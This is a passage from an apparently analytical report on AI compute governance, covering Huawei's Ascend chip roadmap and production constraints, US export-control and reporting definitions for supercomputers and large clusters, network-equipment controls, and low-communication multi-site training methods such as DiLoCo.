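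Much of the planned improvement is at 4 bits, which is mainly useful for inference. In 2025 Huawei promised that the 970 would perform 4,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 8,000 trillion at 4 bits. The new figures are 3,600 trillion at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Nvidia's VR200, due at the end of 2026, is far ahead at 4 bits, with 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference.

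The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the largest machine Huawei has announced with the 950DT, would join 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and occupy 1,000 square meters. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144 rack, with 56.8 times as many chips. The Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, would have 15,488 chips.

In July 2026 Huawei showed an Atlas 950 with only 1,024 chips. It performs one quintillion 8-bit operations per second, according to a Russian news report, *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026). The report repeats the claim that the Atlas 950 is 6.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's NVL144 rack, but that figure applies to the full version, which is eight times the size of the machine on show. By Huawei's own comparison, the smaller machine has only about 84 percent of the rack's computing power. The report also gives the delay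 between chips as 3 microseconds, which Xu had described the year before as too slow for the Atlas 950 when he promised 2.1 microseconds.

Huawei's network researchers had already described a system of this size in *UB-Mesh* (2025). Each rack holds 64 accelerators in a grid, with direct links between all the chips in the same row or column, and 16 racks form a group of 1,024. In an eight-by-eight grid, each chip would link directly to 14 others. Such a network can carry much of its traffic without switches, though some data has to pass through an intermediate chip.

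Huawei said in September 2026 that the Atlas 950 was in large-scale commercial use. The 950DT chip was not due until the end of that year, so these systems may use the 950PR, which Huawei also planned to sell in SuperPoD servers. Tom's Hardware found no 8,192-chip version on Huawei's website and doubted that adoption was fast. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

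### How many chips Huawei can make

The CloudMatrix 384 compensates for weak chips by using many of them, so it is useful only if Huawei can make enough. McGuire collected estimates of Chinese AI chip production in 2025. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans estimated 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei alone. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked memory.

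McGuire assumes that Huawei will make one million chips in 2026 in his central case and two million in his high case. He assumes that Nvidia will make 6.75 million that year, most of them several times as powerful. Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

Huawei's sales figures provide a rough check on estimates of its chip production. It had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems by September 2025 and over 1,000 a year later. If every system has all 384 chips, they contain about 384,000 910Cs, of which Huawei installed roughly 270,000 in that year. This fits the lower production estimates better than the higher ones, but it leaves out chips sold in smaller servers and all of the 950 series. If each 910C has 60 percent of an H100's performance, 1,000 systems are equivalent to about 230,000 H100s,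 roughly the computing power of one very large American cluster in 2025.

Processor dies were the first constraint. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C that the US government and outside laboratories had obtained contained dies from TSMC. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. That many 910Cs would fill about 2,700 CloudMatrix machines.

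For later chips, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. McGuire believes that export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometer generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100, released in 2020. Patel and colleagues are less confident that the controls will limit production. They expected SMIC to be able to make nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and they argue that it could make very large numbers of Ascend dies if a smaller share were defective. The two views differ mostly on how much SMIC can produce, since it could expand greatly without moving to a newer process.

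Memory may be the tighter constraint. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mainly from Samsung, before the December 2024 export ban. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. This figure is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's other estimate that a memory shortage would limit production to 300,000 chips in 2025, unless Huawei had already used much of the stockpile or was saving it.

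More memory reached China after the ban through the exemption for packaged memory. Patel and colleagues describe companies shipping Samsung stacks there attached to cheap logic dies. Unlike the H20, these packages were apparently designed so that Chinese buyers could easily remove the stacks. Patel and colleagues believe the manufacturers used weak solder for this purpose.

Huawei says the 950 series uses high-bandwidth memory of its own design. If a Chinese manufacturer can produce it in volume, the memory ban will matter much less, and forecasts based on the old stockpile will be too low. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT, the main Chinese candidate, was a year away from any reasonable volume. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) and Tom's Hardware report that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand. This makes it unlikely that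 Huawei has solved its problems with both dies and memory, though it is unclear which is the main one.

### Could governments control the network parts?

Because the CloudMatrix depends so much on its network, governments might try to restrict optical modules, switch chips or fiber. Such controls would slow Huawei only if it needed foreign suppliers, and Patel and colleagues count domestic production of networking equipment among China's strengths. Huawei designs its own switch chips and protocol for the scale-up network. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei has developed 11 kinds of chip around this protocol and an optical component called Hi-ONE that sits beside the processor. One Hi-ONE carries 7.2 Tb/s, as much as 18 of the CloudMatrix's optical modules. Huawei calls it the first product of its type in mass production.

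Chinese companies also supply optical modules to the rest of the world. Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers, and American data center operators are important customers. A ban on selling modules to China would therefore have little effect on Huawei, and China could delay American data centers by banning module exports.

American companies have a stronger position in some components. Most modules at these speeds contain a signal processor, usually from Broadcom or Marvell. But the CloudMatrix uses linear modules, which omit this processor and rely on the chips at either end to correct the signal. Broadcom and Nvidia are also the leading suppliers of fast data center switch chips outside China. Controls on chipmaking equipment could also affect Huawei's own switch chips, though direct links like those in UB-Mesh reduce how many Huawei needs.

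Fiber would be even harder to restrict. Corning in the United States, Prysmian in Italy and YOFC in China make it in large quantities, mostly for telecom networks. Telephone companies, internet providers and ordinary cloud services also buy fast optical modules and switches, so a restriction based on speed alone would affect much trade unrelated to AI. If regulators set the limit above the speeds that telecom companies commonly use, Huawei could use more of the slower modules. With 200 Gb/s modules, for example, a CloudMatrix would need about 13,800 instead of 6,900. That would make the machine more expensive and less reliable, but the accelerators could still exchange data at the same rate.

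Accelerators are easier to control than optical modules because they depend on few suppliers and are used in smaller quantities. The main suppliers are Nvidia, TSMC and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). The 1,000 systems that Huawei has deployed contain about 384,000 accelerators but nearly seven million optical modules, which are much harder to track and have many other uses.

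Patel and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what Huawei needs to make the chips: memory, manufacturing tools, servicing for those tools, and chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. These controls would also need better enforcement than existing ones.

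## Clusters defined by network speed or physical volume, 2022 to 2024

Limits on individual chips do not stop a buyer from connecting thousands of weaker chips that the rules allow, so between 2022 and 2024 the US government also tried to define whole installations. The export rules of October 2022 define a supercomputer by its computing speed and the space it fills. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a large computing cluster by its computing speed, its network speed and its location in a single data center. In September 2024 BIS proposed a definition that raised the network speed threshold and dropped the location condition. The supercomputer definition can block an export, but the other two would only have required owners to report their clusters. Both reporting definitions lost their basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

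### The export-control definition of a supercomputer

The regulatory text quoted by the Institute for Progress defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. According to a note to the definition, the volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, enough for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 feet. The envelope may include empty floor between racks and adjacent floors of a building. Another note describes supercomputers as typically having thousands of closely coupled cores, but the definition sets no minimum network speed.

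Exporters need a license for certain goods if they know the goods will go into a supercomputer in China. The restriction covers chips far below the limits of 3A090. It extends to ECCN 3A991.p, which a chip can meet with only 8 trillion operations per second, so it covers the H20. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the restriction from China and Macau to Macau and all of Country Group D:5.

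The 64-bit figure suits traditional supercomputer work, such as simulating weapons. The volume condition presumably separates a dense machine from the same amount of computing spread across a large data center, but it is rather loose. The institute points out that the definition leaves open whether cooling systems count toward the volume and how much floor space to include.

### How many chips make a supercomputer

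For AI chips, the answer depends mostly on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. The H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second in the standard 32-bit format and about 495 trillion in TF32, which IFP counts as 32-bit. TF32 is an Nvidia format that takes 32-bit numbers but drops part of their precision before multiplying them.

| Limit | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 1,493 | about 100,000 |
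| 200 petaflops at 32 bits, standard format | 2,986 | 4,546 |
| 200 petaflops at 32 bits, TF32 | 405 | 2,703 |

A cluster counts as a supercomputer at 51 servers of eight H100s if TF32 qualifies as "single-precision", the term in the definition, and at 187 servers if it doesn't, because the cluster then reaches the 64-bit limit first. The term seems to refer more naturally to the standard 32-bit format, since TF32 multiplies with only about the precision of a 16-bit format. But TF32 performance better reflects a chip's speed at AI.

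Either way, a cluster reaches the speed limit long before it fills the envelope. The institute estimates that 2,703 H20s, with four servers to a rack and normal aisles, would take up about 15,300 cubic feet. At that spacing, the envelope would hold roughly 7,400 chips.

A company could get around the volume condition by putting one H20 server in each rack instead of four. Any 41,600 cubic feet of the hall would then contain about 137 petaflops, counting TF32, and the company could extend the hall indefinitely without any space of that size reaching 200 petaflops. This would require four times the floor area and longer cables. With H100s, the company would have to leave most of the racks empty.

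### The claims about Tencent and DeepSeek

In April 2025 IFP argued that Chinese companies had probably already built supercomputers in this sense and were about to build more. On future use, it argued that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have to split the pending order for 1.3 million H20s among at least 494 clusters to keep each one below the limit. Using the standard 32-bit format lowers this to about 290, which is still implausible because the companies want large clusters, which train models more efficiently.

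The evidence about Tencent's existing installations is weaker. Tencent's public code for its language model Hunyuan-Large mentions H20s, but the instructions cover only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. The institute inferred that Tencent had also used H20s for the main training, which took a reported 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On 2,700 H20s, that training would have taken four to nine months, whereas DeepSeek's V3, a model of similar size, took less than two months. The institute therefore concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

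A footnote to the same estimate instead gives 67 to 151 days, which fits a cluster of 4,546 H20s, the limit in the standard format. A company might well accept a training run of up to five months, so by that figure Tencent could have stayed within the limit without much difficulty.

The claim about DeepSeek also depends on the number format. If Nvidia left the H100's 32-bit speeds unchanged in the H800, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would have a capacity of about 1,010 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, but only 137 petaflops in the standard 32-bit format, which is below the limit. The H800's 64-bit speed is too low to matter. However, DeepSeek may have had more chips in the same building, and about 3,000 H800s would have reached the limit in either TF32 or the standard 32-bit format.

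Even a clear case would not prove that Nvidia broke the rule, because the rule depends on what the exporter knew. IFP considered the size of the H20 order a "red flag" that obliged Nvidia to ask how the buyers would use the chips. It conceded that verifying the answers would be hard and might require inspectors to count the chips in each cluster and measure the space they occupy.

The institute later added a note saying the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restriction. In its account of the April 2025 license requirement, Nvidia mentioned only a risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer, not a finding against Tencent, DeepSeek or anyone else.

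### The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to make anyone with a potential large-scale cluster report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to machines that met three:

- they stood together in a single data center
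- networking of over 100 Gb/s connected them "transitively"
- they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. H100 servers, with their 400 Gb/s ports, easily met the network condition. The order did not specify how many bits each operation used or whether to include the speedup from sparsity, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold could vary by a factor of four.

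| Speed counted | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 16 bits, dense | about 101,000 |
| 8 bits, dense | about 50,500 |
| 16 bits, with sparsity | about 50,500 |
| 8 bits, with sparsity | about 25,300 |

In 2023 the 16-bit dense figure was the obvious one to use, since developers mostly trained at 16 bits. But a year later DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic at 8 bits, so the phrase "for training AI" no longer made clear which figure to use.

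The threshold is far above the one for supercomputers, which can be reached with a few hundred H100s, or at most about 1,500. That fits the order's purpose, which was to inform the government about the largest American AI projects. The order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the threshold would need about 33 days to perform that many operations if its chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, as DeepSeek's appear to have done. By June 2025, xAI's Colossus had about 2.7 times the threshold capacity at 16-bit precision.

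The order also applied the cluster definition to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring these companies to report a foreigner's training run if the model could be useful for malicious hacking. Until the department defined such models, the order's provisional definition covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer could therefore have stayed outside it by training the same model on a cluster that failed one condition.

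### The 2024 reporting proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set out how the Commerce Department would turn the order into a permanent regulation. The proposed text, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but added "without sparsity" and specified that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Only the bit length remained open. Depending on which bit length applied, an owner of H100s would have had to report at about 101,000 chips or at 50,500.

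BIS also raised the network figure from 100 to 300 Gb/s and dropped the words about a single data center. It presented the new figure as an updated parameter, invited comments on it, and gave no specific reason for the increase. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted the increase in a client alert.

One plausible explanation is that 300 Gb/s falls between two common port speeds, the 200 Gb/s of servers with A100s and the 400 Gb/s of those with H100s. The new figure would have covered current AI clusters but not older or more general data centers. It may also have compensated for the missing location condition. Cloud companies connect their data centers with fast trunk lines, and if a cluster includes every machine that these lines connect, directly or indirectly, a company's whole network could count as one cluster. A higher speed makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because trunk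 lines also run at 400 Gb/s and above. But the regulatory text refers to "data center networking", so a company could have argued that lines between cities do not count.

Companies and individuals in the United States, and the foreign branches of American companies, would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It had already sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024.

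The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code. A further order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review all regulations and other agency actions taken under Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposal, but not necessarily BIS's power to collect such information, because BIS had relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense.

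### Splitting, slowing and upgrading a cluster

Suppose a company has 120,000 H100s, enough to exceed all three thresholds. The table shows whether each definition would still cover the company if it split the chips equally between two sites or chose a slower network.

| Change | Supercomputer definition | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, link above 300 Gb/s | yes | only if 8-bit speed counts | yes |
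| Two sites, slower link | yes | only if 8-bit speed counts | only if 8-bit speed counts |
| One site, 200 Gb/s ports | yes | yes | no |
| One site, 100 Gb/s ports | yes | no | no |

Splitting a large cluster in half hardly helps a company avoid the supercomputer definition, because each half is still far above the limit. A company could split up a few thousand H20s to stay under it, but 100,000 would require at least 23 sites if performance is measured in the standard format, or 38 if it is measured in TF32. Under the 2023 order, by contrast, two sites of 60,000 H100s would each have had 59 percent of the threshold capacity at 16 bits. Whether they could still train one model together depends on the training method.

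Developers could have avoided both reporting definitions by using a slower network, with fairly little loss of training speed. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, each chip sends about 12.5 GB per step through its network port. This takes 0.25 seconds at 400 Gb/s, 0.5 seconds at 200 and 1 second at 100. If no communication overlaps with computation, a step takes about 10 percent longer with 200 Gb/s ports than with 400, and 29 percent longer with 100. Developers can avoid much of that delay by overlapping the two, though models that send more data between servers would slow down more.

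Neither definition explains how to count parallel links. A company could therefore have replaced each 400 Gb/s port with four 100 Gb/s ports and claimed that no connection exceeded the limit, which might have spared it any delay. The October 2022 chip rule avoided this problem by adding up the speed of all of a chip's connections.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the reporting threshold if they are newer. With Nvidia's B300, about 22,000 chips are enough at 8 bits and 7,100 at 4 bits. The choice of precision also makes a large difference for the US Department of Energy's planned Equinox system. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reports that Equinox will have 10,000 Blackwell chips and that a larger companion, Solstice, will have 100,000. Nvidia claims 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for the two together, or 20 petaflops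 per chip. At that rate, Equinox alone would have twice the threshold capacity. If its chips match those in Nvidia's GB200 rack, however, it would have only a quarter of the threshold capacity at 16 bits and half at 8 bits.

The reach of the supercomputer definition changes less predictably over time, because AI chips no longer improve at every precision. The B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 67 trillion. Reaching 100 petaflops at 64 bits would take about 77,000 B300s, so in practice a B300 cluster counts as a supercomputer only if it reaches the 32-bit limit.

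All of these tests depend on owners reporting honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that the order relied on self-reported figures with no independent way to check them. Cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power use for billing and other business purposes, and an inspector could compare reports with those records. But each company's records cover only its own machines, so they would not show that a customer had split a training run among several providers.

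### Switches, optical modules and other network equipment

A government that wanted to limit clusters could also restrict the equipment that connects their computers. The US control list does this only to a small extent. ECCN 4A003.g covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external links that each carry more than 2.0 GB/s (16 Gb/s) in one direction. A single port on an H100 server is 25 times as fast. Almost every modern data center switch exceeds the limit, but exporters do not normally treat an ordinary Ethernet switch as specially designed for combining computers, because it also carries web and storage traffic. The entry also excludes internal connections, such as backplanes, and passive equipment, such as plain cables.

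The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2008) made equipment under 4A003.g eligible for two license exceptions. One of them, CIV, let exporters sell to civilian customers in China without a license. BIS abolished CIV in 2020, so this equipment now generally needs a license for China.

InfiniBand and NVLink switches are harder to classify than Ethernet switches because their main purpose is to make many machines or chips work as one. IFP nevertheless described NVLink switches as free of export controls in its analysis of the H200. This may be because NVLink mostly joins chips within a server or rack, which exporters can regard as an internal connection.

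Most ordinary switches, routers and optical modules fall under ECCN 5A991, a telecommunications entry that requires a license for only a few destinations, not including China. Equipment with encryption usually falls under 5A992 if it is mass-market, or under the stricter 5A002. Exporters can sell most 5A992 products to civilian customers in China without a license, and a license exception covers many sales of 5A002 products.

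The ".z" paragraphs apply to goods that contain controlled AI chips. The October 2022 rule covered any other item on the control list that met the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090, but exporters had to work out which entries were affected. A year later BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine entries, including those for encryption products. A server with H100s therefore still needs a license if its encryption features place it under 5A992 instead of 4A090. These paragraphs rarely affect network equipment, because a switch chip mainly forwards data and has far too little processing performance to fall under 3A090.

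Exporters therefore do not normally need a license to sell an ordinary data center switch or optical module to a civilian customer in China. The main exceptions depend on the buyer and the use. Exporters need a license to sell even uncontrolled equipment to companies on the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign parties, which includes Huawei. They also need one for many sales to the Chinese military.

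The supercomputer restriction can also apply to some switches. IFP's list of the goods it covers includes computers, electronic assemblies and components in the encryption entries 5A002 and 5A992, but nothing in the telecommunications entry 5A991. An exporter who knows that a switch will go into a Chinese supercomputer may therefore need a license if the switch encrypts data, but may not need one for an equally fast switch without encryption.

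## Training one model across several data centers

Officials who wrote the cluster definitions of 2023 and 2024 assumed that a very large training run needs a fast network. Developers can now spread a run over several data centers in two ways. They can link the sites with extremely fast fiber and synchronize every training step, or let each site train alone for many steps and combine the results periodically. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the first approach needs a link of several terabits per second, while the second can work with a few gigabits per second. A limit on links between sites would slow the first approach far more than the second, although no public run has tested the second at frontier scale.

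### Why developers use several sites

Companies train one model across several data centers mainly because of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, and few places can quickly supply several times that much. *ИИ на селе*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, points out that power tends to be scarce and expensive in cities and cheaper in the countryside. Land and permits for very large campuses are also hard to get. A company that cannot build one huge site may still be able to use several smaller ones that already have power and fiber.

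In 2025, Sevilla and Troynikov found it technically feasible to join 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber and a total power supply of 10 gigawatts, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Ten gigawatts would power about 6.7 million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The average site would need about 435 megawatts.

Training across several sites also lets a developer use spare capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an article from Google DeepMind, describes combining idle chips at different locations, including chips of different generations. Mixing generations helps because new hardware does not reach every data center at the same time.

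### Synchronizing every step over fast fiber

The first approach uses the same training algorithm as a single data center, with data parallelism between the sites. Each site holds at least one copy of the model. In every step, the chips at each site add up their gradients, and then the sites exchange the sums, so only one set of gradients per site has to cross the long link. Tensor parallelism stays inside the servers. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as training at one site, so a slow link makes training take longer but does not reduce the model's quality.

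Companies have developed network equipment for this purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that Google introduced a network architecture called Virgo in 2026 for AI work that needs more space and power than one data center has. Google intends to run a whole campus as one system, with specialized networks for traffic between accelerators, between servers and between data centers. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switch chips and optical links for sites that are farther apart. In 2025 Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS, Ethernet technology that adjusts to the distance between sites, and Broadcom announced Jericho4, a switch chip for long-distance links.

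Long routes need different switches because of the delay. Over 1,000 kilometers, a message and its reply take about 10 milliseconds. A site sending at 10 Tb/s will send another 12.5 GB before it can receive a warning that the far end is congested. If the switches cannot store that data, they drop some of it and the sender has to resend it. The Jericho4 switch chip uses high-bandwidth memory as a buffer because a switch chip's built-in memory is much too small.

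A commercial system went on sale in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that WhiteFibre joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of leased fiber. WhiteFibre claims a bandwidth of 136 Tb/s; an earlier test reached 111.2 Tb/s. The company guarantees a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, which is plausible because light takes about 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 kilometers and back in fiber.

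The 136 Tb/s link between the two sites can carry as much traffic as the network ports of 340 H100s, and a site with 10,000 H100s has 10,000 such ports. The link is ample for exchanging gradients once per step, but far too slow for every chip to reach every chip at the other site at full speed. Although WhiteFibre presents the two sites as one logical cluster, software still has to keep the heaviest traffic inside each building. Operators usually try to place such sites within about 60 kilometers of each other, according to ServerNews.

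### How DiLoCo works

The second approach, low-communication training, changes the algorithm itself. The best-known version is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted from methods for training on data spread over many devices. One round has four stages:

1. All sites start from the same parameters, θ, and each has its own share of the training data.
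2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters). The copies gradually drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the old parameters. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

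With *k* sites, the averaged update is:

Δ = (1/*k*) × the sum over all sites of (θ at the start of the round − θ at that site after *H* steps)

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites finish the round with 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their average, Δ, is 0.07. If the outer optimizer subtracted Δ, the new value would be 0.93, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, momentum can push it below 0.93. Nesterov momentum worked better than simple averaging in the 2023 experiments.

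Each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange, because it contains one difference for every parameter. But exchanges happen only once every *H* steps, which divides total traffic by *H*.

The main 2023 experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips, with 500 local steps per round. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronized training with the same data and computing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Another synchronized run, which split the same amount of data into eight times as many smaller steps, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher with 1,000 local steps per round than with 50.

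These results showed that the method worked but gave little evidence about large models. The largest model had 400 million parameters, and the main run began from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

### Later versions and larger runs

In the original DiLoCo, sites exchange nothing for hundreds of steps, then send everything at once while their chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to fix this. Sites send the model in fragments at different times, which cut the peak load eightfold for a model with 24 layers. They keep training while a fragment is in transit. They also send each value as a 4-bit number but add the values up at 32 bits.

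The 2025 tests compared Streaming DiLoCo with synchronized training on a model with 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens of training data. Synchronized training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, about 400 times as much as the 11 terabytes exchanged with Streaming DiLoCo. Exchanging data every 100 steps accounts for a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers plausibly account for the other factor of four. Both models ended with the same loss (prediction error). Over a 1 Gb/s link, the estimated training time was 1,097 hours for synchronized training and 8.75 hours for Streaming DiLoCo. Over an infinitely fast link, it was 6.75 hours for either method.

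The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also removes the need for sites to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is exchanged every 24 steps. A central program on ordinary processors collects the fragments. It can proceed with a contribution from one group of chips, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and a group that has failed can rejoin later.

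In a test with two generations of Google's TPU accelerators, the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time when training waited for every group. Without any waiting, they were always busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a brief wait, they were also always busy, and the score was 37.0.

Much of the benefit comes from tolerating hardware failures, which would help even within a single site. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a system, eight independent groups did useful work 88 percent of the time. Douillard's article compares this with 27 percent for conventional training, but that figure is for a system that stops completely at every failure. A fairer comparison is with synchronized systems that can continue with the remaining chips, which reached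 58 percent.

Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard writes that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization and that existing internet connections between data centers could provide the bandwidth.

The largest run in the table is Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet. Rahman reports that it compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Its method saves what the compression leaves out and adds it to the next update, so errors do not build up. The chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, even though they paused training to send data.

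| Run | Model size | Groups or sites | Saving in communication | Cost in quality or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 groups | 500 times less data | none: perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 2 groups | 400 times less data | none in loss; 30% more time at 1 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, comparison (2026) | 5 billion | 8 groups | 0.84 Gb/s needed instead of 198, in a simulation | text score 69.8, against 70.1 |
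| Decoupled DiLoCo, real sites (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | ran on 2 to 5 Gb/s | no separate quality figure in Douillard's article |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | participants over the internet | 146 times, from compression | 5.5% of time not spent computing |

The comparisons are with synchronized training, except in the last two rows. Douillard's article also gives average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for synchronized training. These are probably for the 5-billion-parameter model, because the technical paper gives almost the same averages for it.

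### An example with 400 billion parameters

Suppose two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, its gradients take up 800 GB, or 6.4 terabits. Each site has to send and receive that much, which it can do at the same time if the link has its full speed in both directions. The exchange then takes 0.64 seconds at 10 Tb/s and 64 seconds at 100 Gb/s. The travel time of light adds only a few milliseconds.

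Suppose also that the arithmetic for one step takes 10 seconds, roughly what 16,000 H100s would need for 24 million tokens at 35 percent of their peak speed. The average load on the link is then 640 Gb/s if the sites exchange gradients in every step. If they synchronize every 100 steps, it falls to 6.4 Gb/s, and also sending 4-bit numbers reduces it to 1.6 Gb/s. The table shows how long training would take compared with training over an infinitely fast link, if the chips stopped computing during each exchange.

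| Capacity between the sites | Every step, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tb/s | 1.06 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 100 Gb/s | 7.4 times | 1.06 times | 1.02 times |
| 5 Gb/s | 129 times | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 641 times | 7.4 times | 2.6 times |

Training slows down less if the chips keep computing while they send data. At 5 Gb/s, a 4-bit exchange takes 320 seconds and a round of 100 steps takes 1,000 seconds, so the exchange could in principle finish without delaying training. At 1 Gb/s, the exchange would take 1,600 seconds, and even then each round would take 60 percent longer.

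In 2025 simulations of Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues similarly estimated that 1 to 5 Gb/s between sites would let chips spend 95 percent of their time computing, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The requirement did not grow with the model because larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending. Synchronized training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s for the three sizes.

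Low-communication training has some drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Each site must also store the old parameters and the outer optimizer's records, so parameters and optimizer data take up about two thirds more memory than in synchronized training. The 2025 version can keep most of the extra data in ordinary server memory, so for a model with 100 billion parameters, accelerators need only about 2 percent more memory. The method may also produce a slightly worse model for the same amount of computing.

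### Reinforcement learning, inference and stored data

The example describes pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text and all sites must repeatedly synchronize its parameters. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks. One site can update the model while others generate attempts with a recent copy. The generating sites send back mainly text, and a billion tokens at 4 bytes each take up only 4 GB. The updating site must send out new parameters from time to time, which takes 64 seconds at 100 Gb/s for the 400-billion-parameter model, but the generating sites can keep using the old copy during the transfer.

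Rahman also treats reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as easier to distribute than pretraining. But if several sites update the model together, they have to exchange gradients or parameter differences, as in pretraining.

Inference needs even less traffic between sites. Each data center can hold its own copy of the model and serve its own users, so the sites have little to exchange after a new version arrives. A prompt of 8,192 tokens is only about 33 kilobytes.

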